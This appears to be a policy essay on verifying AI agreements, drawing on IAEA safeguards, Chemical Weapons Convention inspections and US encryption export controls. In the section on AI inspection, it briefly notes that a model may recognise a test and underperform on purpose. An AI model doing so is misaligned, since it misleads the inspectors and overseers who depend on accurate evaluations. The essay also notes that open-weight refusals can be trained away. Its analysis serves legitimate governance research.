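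Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, call the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq. That is a little generous, because the agency also missed Libya's secret purchases of enrichment equipment and a building in Syria that it later judged very likely to have been a reactor. Still, very few countries have built nuclear weapons since 1968, and a government that wants to cheat now has to hide a whole supply chain.

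### To whom the agency answers

The agency does well on the first of the five questions. It acts under a treaty and an agreement with each state, and 35 governments sit on its Board, none with a veto. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the conference of all members elects the other 22.

Public disclosure is much weaker. Safeguards rules from the 1960s, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), forbid the agency to publish what it learns from inspections, apart from summary lists and whatever else the Board and the states concerned agree to release. Later agreements keep most of this confidentiality. Each year the agency publishes a short statement and sends the detailed version to governments. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for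 2018* (IAEA, 2019), for instance, is marked "For official use only". States would not open their plants if inspectors published commercial secrets, but the secrecy also prevents citizens from checking the agency's work.

The Director General gives the Board reasons, sometimes in great detail, and the inspected state can dispute them. People who live beside the plant have no right to receive these reasons or dispute them. The agency does valuable work in making governments accountable to one another, but each government still decides how accountable it will be to its own people.

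The agency has no police and cannot close a plant. After a violation, its Board can cut off technical help, suspend the state's privileges and report the violation to the Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind all UN members, and any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto them.

Inspectors have had no access to the Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. At the time, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month, as it reminded Iran in July 2025 (IAEA, 2025). In January 2026 it warned that without declarations and access it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. Iran replied that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable (IAEA, 2026). A second war began on 28 February,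 and more nuclear sites were attacked.

The dispute was still unresolved in November. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran has a real grievance, because countries attacked sites that were under inspection. But a government hiding uranium would also want to keep inspectors out, and without inspections the agency cannot tell which motive explains Iran's refusal.

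The Security Council wrote its 2015 resolution on Iran so that old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which meant that no permanent member could veto their return. They returned in September 2025, although Russia and China dispute that this was lawful. The sanctions were the kind of punishment Baruch wanted, one that nobody could veto, but they did not get the inspectors back in.

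### Counting chips instead of plutonium

Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have cited the IAEA as a model for governing AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a detailed version. Each country would first regulate its own developers, requiring risk assessments before large training runs and audits of data centres. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that national regulators applied them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that complied could import the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors would count these chips, and access to them would give countries a reason to accept inspection.

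Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, tracking each change of owner, and auditing a random sample. As with the plutonium store, the chips at the start, plus deliveries, minus exports and scrap, should equal the chips in the building. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because they can be counted exactly.

The significant quantity is harder to choose. A common legal threshold for a frontier model is 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute. If a chip does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, as a leading chip of 2023 could, a run of that size needs about 32,000 chips for three months or 8,000 for a year. A developer willing to wait would therefore need to hide far fewer chips. Training also does not use up the chips, so the same 8,000 could train another model the following year.

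Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, since the same chip can run a hospital's diagnostic tool or train a forbidden model. Belfield describes one proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors would learn whether the chip was in use without seeing what it was working on. The check would work roughly like a seal on a can of plutonium, but only if the owner cannot fake the answers.

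### Is computing power like uranium or like clay?

The consultants of 1946 thought control was possible because atomic energy needed a rare material. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no such material. Chips are the closest equivalent, but smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and anyone who has a model's trained weights can copy them without limit. Afina and Lewis add that plutonium and enriched uranium leave traces an inspector can measure, while software does not.

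Belfield replies that the supply of chips is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear equipment. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, while only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. He also expects the largest training runs of 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Nobody can easily hide a building that uses that much power, or the power lines that feed it. Backovsky and Bryson make the more general point in *Going Nuclear?* that all computing takes space, energy and equipment.

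This is a good answer for new frontier training runs, as long as they need enormous data centres. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved greatly or if developers could spread training over many small sites, and algorithms have improved quickly since he wrote. His answer also doesn't help with weights that already exist, because a thief who copies a finished model needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it, and inspectors could not search every computer for the copy.

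Another objection is that AI offers no clear line for an agency to guard, as AI Frontiers concludes. One atomic bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas a slightly better AI model is only slightly more useful. Hatz also observes that AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material. The IAEA's experience weakens this objection a little, because the agency has worked for decades with a figure for plutonium that is partly a convention. Hatz suggests agreeing in advance on dangerous capabilities that would trigger restrictions, but nobody can yet measure such capabilities as reliably as inspectors can weigh plutonium. Zaidi and Dafoe raise the related problem that a country gains little from more bombs once it can be sure of retaliating, but there is no obvious point at which more powerful AI stops being worth having.

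Private companies' lead in AI makes international inspection harder but doesn't rule it out. Governments can bind their companies by law, and inspectors already visit private factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a company may lobby its government against a treaty that would slow it down, and a government may know less about a model it has to declare than the company that built it.

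Most uses of AI are also civilian, and they are far more varied than those of nuclear technology. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, so strict control of uranium inconveniences relatively few people, whereas strict control of computing power could affect medicine, education and almost every office. Belfield would limit the burden by regulating only the largest training runs, which few companies can afford. AI Frontiers instead proposes giving the work to existing bodies, such as those that oversee aviation, medicines and telecommunications. These bodies could set standards for particular uses, but they would not notice a dangerous model that a company kept for itself.

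Backovsky and Bryson think critics pay too much attention to the differences between nuclear technology and AI, and too little to the IAEA itself. The agency has its own laboratories, staff who understand what they inspect, and some independence from its most powerful members. In 2003 its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the United States by telling the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. He was right, but the United States invaded anyway. An AI agency could learn a lot from how the IAEA earned the standing to contradict a powerful member, though governments would still decide whether to act on its findings.

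An AI treaty that copied the nuclear bargain would also have to decide which countries counted as the equivalent of nuclear-weapon states. The obvious candidates are the United States and China, whose companies train the most capable models. If they accepted inspection only when they chose to, the agency would inspect nearly everyone except the most important developers. Hatz warns that restricting other countries' access to chips could also deepen the rivalry the treaty was meant to reduce.

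### The United States and China in late 2026

By the end of 2026, the United States and China were discussing AI, but not yet inspection. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" without specifying them, while according to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

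A channel for incidents is more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than like the IAEA. It could stop an accident from becoming a crisis without requiring either side to reveal its models or count its chips. Neither government has publicly accepted anything like the first step of safeguards, a declaration of what it has. AI Frontiers has also published the argument that they don't need to wait for tamper-proof chips, because each could give auditors full access to its main AI companies. The consultants of 1946 expected Americans to find foreign inspectors prying into their industrial secrets as obnoxious as anyone else would.

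## The Chemical Weapons Convention: inspecting private companies

American chemical companies have let foreign inspectors into their plants since 2000 under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, noted in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) that earlier arms-control treaties had rarely affected private firms. The convention covers thousands of ordinary factories, which makes it the closest precedent for inspecting AI companies.

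### What companies declare

Many dangerous chemicals are also useful. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The treaty therefore counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. This definition covers new poisons as soon as somebody invents them.

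Inspectors need something more definite, so the treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules and adds a broad fourth group. The amounts below are annual.

| Group | Examples | Declaration required above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with few other uses | Sarin, VX, ricin | 100 g | 100 g |
| Schedule 2: chemicals close to a weapon, with modest commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
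| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Smaller producers therefore avoid inspections, but governments still learn where the chemicals are. Companies report to their own government, which sends the OPCW a declaration of the past year's activity by the end of March and a forecast for the next year before it begins.

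### One plant, from declaration to inspection

A plant in Texas that made 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year would send its declaration to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that also controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. If the OPCW wanted to inspect the plant, it would tell the State Department.

The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* sets the rules for what happens next. The State Department has about six hours to notify the owner in writing, explaining why the OPCW chose the plant and naming the inspectors. The owner may refuse consent "for any reason or no reason". The government can then ask a federal judge for an administrative warrant, which requires no evidence of wrongdoing. The judge must grant it promptly if officials show, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection, that the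 OPCW followed its selection rules, and that the plant has not already had more than one routine inspection that year. An owner who still blocks the inspectors faces a penalty of up to $25,000 a day and possibly a year in prison.

A BIS team and an FBI agent accompany the inspectors, and the BIS team will come early if the company wants help. BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* advises companies to cover sensitive equipment, black out unrelated parts of records, log off computers and plan a route that avoids secret processes. The company has to identify its own secrets, because BIS will not protect those it does not know about. The 1998 Act bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies from accompanying the inspectors, so the owner need not worry that the inspection will lead to a pollution fine.

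After the company briefs them, the inspectors tour the site, follow the pipes from raw materials to storage, and compare the production logs with the declaration. They can also check the plant's output against the raw materials it bought. Making 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol takes at least 36 tonnes of ethylene oxide, so if the plant bought 60 tonnes, the inspectors will ask where the rest went. They also look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals and may take samples. Their analysis software can run in a restricted mode that reports only chemicals on the treaty's lists, which keeps the plant's other products secret.

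A visit to a Schedule 2 plant lasts at most 96 hours, and one to a Schedule 3 plant at most 24, unless BIS agrees to more. The inspectors draft their findings without giving the plant a pass or fail, and the company helps correct mistakes. About two weeks later, the OPCW sends a final report to the State Department, and BIS gives the plant a copy.

### Challenge inspections and the limits set by Congress

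Routine inspections cover only what a country has declared. To deal with hidden sites, the treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within twelve hours.

No government is known to have demanded a challenge inspection in nearly thirty years, although OPCW inspectors still train for them, according to the OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026). A government that makes an accusation may have to reveal its intelligence sources. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser has helped to clear the government it suspected, which may then demand an inspection in return.

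Congress made challenge inspections harder to carry out in the United States. In *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), the U.S. Department of Justice concluded that an administrative warrant would satisfy the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches at any declared plant, because chemical manufacturers already work under heavy regulation and know that inspectors may come. An undeclared site might require a criminal warrant, based on evidence of a violation. If the government could not get one, the inspection would not go ahead, but the United States would still be complying with the treaty, which lets members respect their constitutions. Congress later went further and required a criminal warrant for every challenge inspection that an owner refuses, even at a declared plant.

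The Act also caps routine inspections of plants in the two least dangerous groups at 20 a year nationwide. It bars inspectors from sending samples to a laboratory abroad and lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The ban on exporting samples does limited harm, because the OPCW has approved laboratories in the United States, though inspectors must rely on an American laboratory to check an American plant. The president's power to refuse is harder to defend, because the treaty gives members no such right and a government with something to hide could copy the American wording.

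### Why chemical companies agreed and drug companies did not

American companies worried about losing trade secrets, being sued or prosecuted, losing trade and paying for compliance, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. Their trade association nevertheless helped negotiators design the inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. Its members wanted nothing to do with poison gas, and they were used to inspectors. They also stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, because from 2000 the treaty forbade member countries to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. The association estimated that this could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports. An AI agreement might win over companies in the same way by letting only inspected developers sell to member countries.

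The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the visits would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Belfield recounts that the American pharmaceutical industry had lobbied against a protocol to protect its trade secrets.

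Both objections had some merit. A vaccine plant and an anthrax plant can use the same tanks, a weapons maker can start from a single vial, and staff can sterilise everything before inspectors arrive. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a microbe that an inspector could carry away on a swab. But inspectors can find evidence of a weapons programme without finding any microbes. In the 1990s, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted making biological weapons.

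AI resembles biology more than chemistry in this respect. Model weights, like a microbial culture, are small, easy to copy and quick to destroy, while the supplies needed to produce them are bulky and their purchase leaves records.

### What the inspectors achieved, and what they missed

Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents and have destroyed all of it, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States finished last, in 2023. The OPCW has carried out more than 3,000 industry inspections, a milestone reported in Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW reaches three thousand industry inspections milestone*. It conducted 200 in 39 countries in 2025 and planned 210 for 2026, though its head warned in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that rising costs and insecurity may prevent some of them.

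Governments committed the worst violations. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but its forces kept using such weapons. In January 2026 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a pressurised gas cylinder near Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people. By March, fifteen months after President Assad fell, the OPCW had resolved only 7 of the 26 problems it had found in Syria's declaration and still had more than 100 places to check. At one base, 75 suspicious cylinders disappeared weeks before inspectors came to see them. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been destroyed at a scrapyard.

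The new government has cooperated, and OPCW members restored Syria's suspended rights in July 2026, as Abdulghany describes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Inspectors gained this kind of access only after the regime changed.

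Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and had destroyed them by 2017. The following year, according to the British government, Russian agents used a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. Russia denies responsibility for both. Epibatidine is not on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals, but the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed that using any toxic chemical to kill someone violates the treaty. Inspectors checking a factory's accounts would not find a few grams made in a secret laboratory.

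The OPCW also has limited power to investigate. Its laboratories found CS, a riot-control gas that the treaty forbids in war, in samples from the battlefield in Ukraine. But members have given it a standing mandate to identify attackers only for attacks in Syria. In March it told members that it could not act on its own initiative over alleged attacks in Sudan.

### What an AI inspector could check

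If countries agreed to require companies to declare every training run above a certain size and test each new model for dangerous skills, inspectors would mainly examine data centres, training records, evaluations and model weights.

Data centres are the easiest sites to inspect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility taxonomy, rates physical inspection as possible now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Inspectors could count chips, as nuclear inspectors count cans of plutonium, and leave cameras behind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds joint monitoring of the entrances, which it estimates will be feasible in under two years. These checks could show that nobody had added or removed chips, but not what the chips had been computing.

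*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for undeclared data centres using infrared satellite images, suppliers' records and checks of building plans for hidden rooms. These methods all work better when training takes place in one huge building than when it is spread over many small sites.

Training records could show whether a declared run produced a given model. A developer saves copies of the weights during training, and an inspector can repeat the calculation between two copies to see whether the result matches. Suppose a run has 1,000 such segments and the company has falsified ten of them. An inspector who repeats 100 chosen at random has about a 65% chance of catching at least one, using a tenth of the original computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes such audits as a way to catch false declarations afterwards. They would not detect a run that the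 company never declared.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one remedy, which is to record a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a cluster of chips. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, so inspectors could tell if the company gave them a false version of the traffic. The fingerprints would provide raw evidence of how the company used its chips, but someone would still have to judge whether that use was allowed.

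*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes automated review of code and algorithms, but warns that improvements in training data, which can make a model more dangerous, are hard to detect or even define.

Inspectors could also run their own evaluations. If a model writes working attack code, that proves it has the skill, but a failure doesn't prove it lacks the skill, because the inspectors may have prompted it poorly or the model may have recognised the test and underperformed. A chemist who finds no sarin in a sample can state the smallest amount the instrument would have detected, but nobody can yet state an equivalent limit for a test of a model's abilities.

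Inspectors would learn little from reading a model's weights, which are an enormous list of unlabelled numbers. Confirming that the model they tested is the one customers use would be more useful. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a proposal for public funding bodies, relies on processors with a sealed area that keeps the weights hidden and issues a signed statement of which model is running. Inspectors could use such statements to catch a company that had shown them a weaker model. They still would not know whether another copy was running elsewhere, and every government involved would have to trust the maker of the processor.

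Many designers of AI agreements also want challenge inspections. Six of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include them, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explicitly takes the OPCW as its model. The chemical treaty's history suggests that governments might never use this power. Random visits to a wide range of sites would probably do more, because no government would have to make an accusation first.

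### Secrets, warrants and missing traces

A chemical company can put a sheet over a reactor during an inspection because the inspectors have only a narrow question to answer. An AI company could similarly keep its weights sealed while inspectors tested the model. Training records are harder to protect, since they contain the methods that competitors most want, and an inspector could remember a good idea without copying a file. Automated review would reduce that risk, but both sides would have to trust the software. A draft US bill would place national evaluators inside AI companies. The companies might worry less about these evaluators than about foreign ones, but other countries would find their work less reassuring.

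Leaks could also be expensive for the government. Under the 1998 Act, a company can sue the United States if an inspector discloses its trade secrets, and once the company has made a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. If the same rule covered frontier models, a leak could lead to a claim for billions of dollars. Belfield proposes inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the visits to protect trade secrets, which would limit the number of claims but not their size.

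The constitutional problem looks manageable for declared data centres. Congress could require declarations, set a neutral method of choosing sites and let judges issue administrative warrants, as it did for chemical plants in 1998. AI developers lack the long history of regulation that the Justice Department relied on for those plants, and in 2015 the Supreme Court named only four industries that it had treated as closely regulated, but that status matters mostly for searches without a warrant. An undeclared data centre would be harder to enter. Heavy electricity use might make officials suspicious, but it would not by itself show a judge that the chips were training a forbidden model, since cryptocurrency miners also use a lot of power.

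Evidence from AI training also disappears more easily than chemical evidence. Nerve agents break down into compounds that can stay in soil for years, and in August 2025 a sample from an undeclared Syrian site still tested positive for a chemical warfare agent. A chip looks the same after training a model as before, and the company can delete its logs. Inspectors would therefore have to collect evidence during a training run, using equipment installed before they had any reason for suspicion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) follows this reasoning and would forbid large clusters of AI chips outside monitored sites, partly on the model of the chemical treaty's declared facilities.

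### What the public would learn

The British government reports to Parliament on these inspections every year. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) shows that the OPCW made five routine inspections in Britain that year, three of them at industrial sites, and left no issues unresolved. The report does not describe what the inspectors saw or name the companies, so someone who lives beside a chemical plant cannot learn from it whether that plant was inspected.

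American law gives legislators more information. Each year the president must send Congress a report that names the companies that submit declarations, gives the cost of each inspection and describes any claims of lost trade secrets, though part of the report is classified. Congressional committees can ask for confidential business information, but the public cannot get it under the Freedom of Information Act, and an official who leaks it can go to prison for five years.

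An AI inspection law could be more open without revealing any weights or training methods. It could require inspectors to publish the names of the company and the model, the date of the visit, and a list of anything the company refused to show them and any questions they could not settle. Companies would probably object most to publishing the unsettled questions, because public doubts about a model could drive customers away even if they later proved unfounded.

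## Encryption as a munition, 1976–2000

From the 1970s to 2000, the US government tried to control encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only a person with the right key can read it. Anyone could copy this software, unlike the material that inspectors check at nuclear and chemical plants. American law treated the software as a weapon, and sending it abroad without permission was a crime.

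### How software became a weapon in law

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 lets the president decide which goods count as "defense articles". These goods make up the United States Munitions List, and exporting them normally requires a licence. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, a wilful violation now carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

The State Department issued the licences, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that the NSA considered how sensitive a product was and who would use it, and gave technical advice on whether the product belonged on the list. The agency knew more about codes than anyone else in government, but it had an obvious interest in refusing licences, because good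 codes sold abroad made foreign communications harder for it to read.

The US Munitions List covered tanks and body armour only if they were military, but its entry for cryptography included any software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". A program that protected a clinic's records could therefore be a munition. In the early 1990s the State Department exempted nine types of product, including smart cards and encryption for financial transactions.

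Anyone unsure whether a product was on the list could ask the State Department and appeal its answer to more senior officials there. In 1989 Congress barred the courts from reviewing these designations, although people could still challenge the controls as unconstitutional. The president has to review the list periodically, report the results to Congress, and give 30 days' notice before removing an item. The system did well on the first of the five questions, because Congress had passed the law and the list was public. It did badly on the last, because an exporter who thought officials had misread the list could appeal only to other officials.

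### The NSA and university researchers

Governments did nearly all advanced work on codes until the 1970s, when academics invented public-key cryptography. Each user has a pair of keys and can publish one of them, so two people can exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. This made the method well suited to computer networks, and the NSA worried that foreign governments would find it useful too.

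In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers planned a symposium that included papers on the new methods. Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to warn the institute that presenting them might lead to prosecution under the 1976 Act. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, attributes the warning to the NSA. But *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that the agency's director denied trying to suppress scholarship, and that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would support the presenters if they were prosecuted.

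The Patent Office could also order inventors to keep their work secret. After George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee invented an encryption device, the office ordered him to keep its principles secret or face up to two years in prison. The order gave no reasons, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both cases caused an outcry in the press, and the office withdrew the orders in 1978.

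The NSA then tried negotiation. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. It proposed a voluntary scheme instead:

1. The NSA invites authors to send it their papers when they submit them to a journal.
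2. It returns each paper promptly and explains any changes or delays it wants, as far as secrecy allows.
3. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author can still ignore the result and publish.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, both of which it settled with the authors. Davida, a member of the group, had dissented because he feared that the voluntary scheme would become compulsory. The NSA was also dissatisfied, because it worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through while a journal and the agency were reviewing it simultaneously.

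The scheme compares well with the secrecy orders on giving reasons and hearing objections. But Wallerstein doubts that it would suit other fields, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA had the expertise to judge them. AI research is far too large for such a scheme, but frontier models are a better fit because only a few companies release them and each release is a distinct event.

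### Forty bits

Software companies, unlike academics, needed to sell products abroad. In 1992 their trade association and the State Department agreed that companies could export programs using two common encryption methods if the keys were at most 40 bits long.

A key is a string of 0s and 1s, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a group of ordinary computers could try within days. *Encryption and U.S. Law* recounts that in mid-1995 two independent groups broke the encryption in the export version of the Netscape web browser this way. The limit was useful to the NSA because such keys were breakable, but anyone else with enough computers could break them too.

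Stronger encryption was legal within the United States, but companies did not want to write and support two versions of each product, so the export limit made it harder to find there too. Some internet standards kept an option for weak "export-grade" keys, and Vermeer notes that this option was still causing security flaws in 2015, fifteen years after the controls were largely lifted.

### PGP and the Clipper chip

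In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) that gave ordinary people strong encryption for email. It reached the internet and quickly spread abroad. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a printed book, which the controls did not cover. In 1997 the company Zimmermann had founded printed a later version, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and turned them back into working software. Even if officials had punished Zimmermann for the original release, they could not have recalled the program.

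The Clinton administration meanwhile proposed that people should have strong encryption if the government kept a spare key, an arrangement called key escrow. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, mainly for telephones. Each chip had its own built-in key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent its identity and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police with legal authority could identify the chip, collect both halves of its key, and decrypt the call.

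To stop people from removing the extra block, the receiving chip checked it and would not work if the check failed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that this check was only 16 bits long, so someone trying random blocks would need about 65,536 attempts, on average, to find one that passed. On the device he tested, this took about 42 minutes. The police would find no usable key in the false block. The delay is too long for starting a phone call but only a minor inconvenience for someone encrypting files.

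Clipper probably would have failed even without Blaze's embarrassing discovery. Few customers wanted a product when the government held a copy of the key, especially one that used a secret method they could not check. Like the safeguards in open-weight AI models, Clipper's worked only if users left it alone. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

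### A debate without classified information

Officials often told critics that they would support the controls if they knew what the government knew. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to examine the policy. Thirteen of the 16 committee members had security clearances and received secret briefings. In the council's report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), these 13 concluded that the secret details were "not central to making policy arguments one way or the other". The secrets mattered in particular operations, but the public could debate the policy without knowing them.

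This finding was important for public accountability because it came from people who had seen the classified material and had little reason to side with the critics. The committee accepted that spies and police had legitimate reasons to read messages, and that export controls had slowed the spread of encryption. But it found that controls could not contain knowledge, even if they held back products, and it concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

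The public might not be able to debate frontier AI as fully as it debated encryption. People don't need secret information to discuss who should decide on a release or how much risk is tolerable. But the case for blocking a particular model may depend on what it did in a test, and publishing the details could teach attackers how to repeat it.

### From the State Department to Commerce

In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's dual-use controls, which now also cover AI chips. The change was smaller than it appeared. Officials still decided each case by asking whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. The regulations ruled out judicial review of the final decision. Commerce normally considered whether foreigners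 could already buy a similar product elsewhere, but the new policy made an exception for encryption.

Companies could now export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop a key-recovery system within two years. Tech Monitor reported that Netscape and Digital Equipment agreed to this, while Microsoft used weaker encryption in its products instead.

The standard 56-bit method was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted in the 1970s and banks used widely. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, showed how weak DES had become by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed it could try every 40-bit key in 12 seconds and every 56-bit key in a little over nine days, but trying every 128-bit key would take more than 100 billion billion years.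 If a small charity could do this, foreign intelligence services probably could too, so anyone could now see that the government was steering customers towards encryption its rivals could break.

Later that year the administration let companies export 56-bit products to most countries without promising key recovery. In September 1999 it announced that they could export encryption of any strength after a technical review, except to seven countries that it accused of supporting terrorism. The rules, which took effect in January 2000, also let people post source code on the internet if they sent the government a copy or the web address. Encryption remained a controlled export, but most people no longer needed permission to publish it.

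### Three people who wanted to publish

In 1994, an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several encryption methods. Officials said he could. He then asked about a computer disk containing the same code, and they told him it was a munition. Karn sued after losing two appeals within the department.

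In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected Karn's claims. Judge Charles Richey held that the 1989 law barred him from reviewing whether the disk belonged on the list. He assumed without deciding that the First Amendment protected source code. But he found that the government was restricting the disk because of what it could do, not because of any idea it expressed, so the restriction only had to serve an important interest and be no broader than necessary. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey replied that this was a foreign-policy judgement he would not second-guess.

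In 1997 an appeals court sent the case back to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, because the bar on judicial review no longer applied once the Commerce Department had taken over encryption controls. Government lawyers then argued there that judges still could not review the decision about the disk. The rules changed again before the courts settled the matter.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper, the source code and instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three. It withdrew its claim over the paper only after he sued. The district judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled in his favour, but she suspended her 1997 injunction while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

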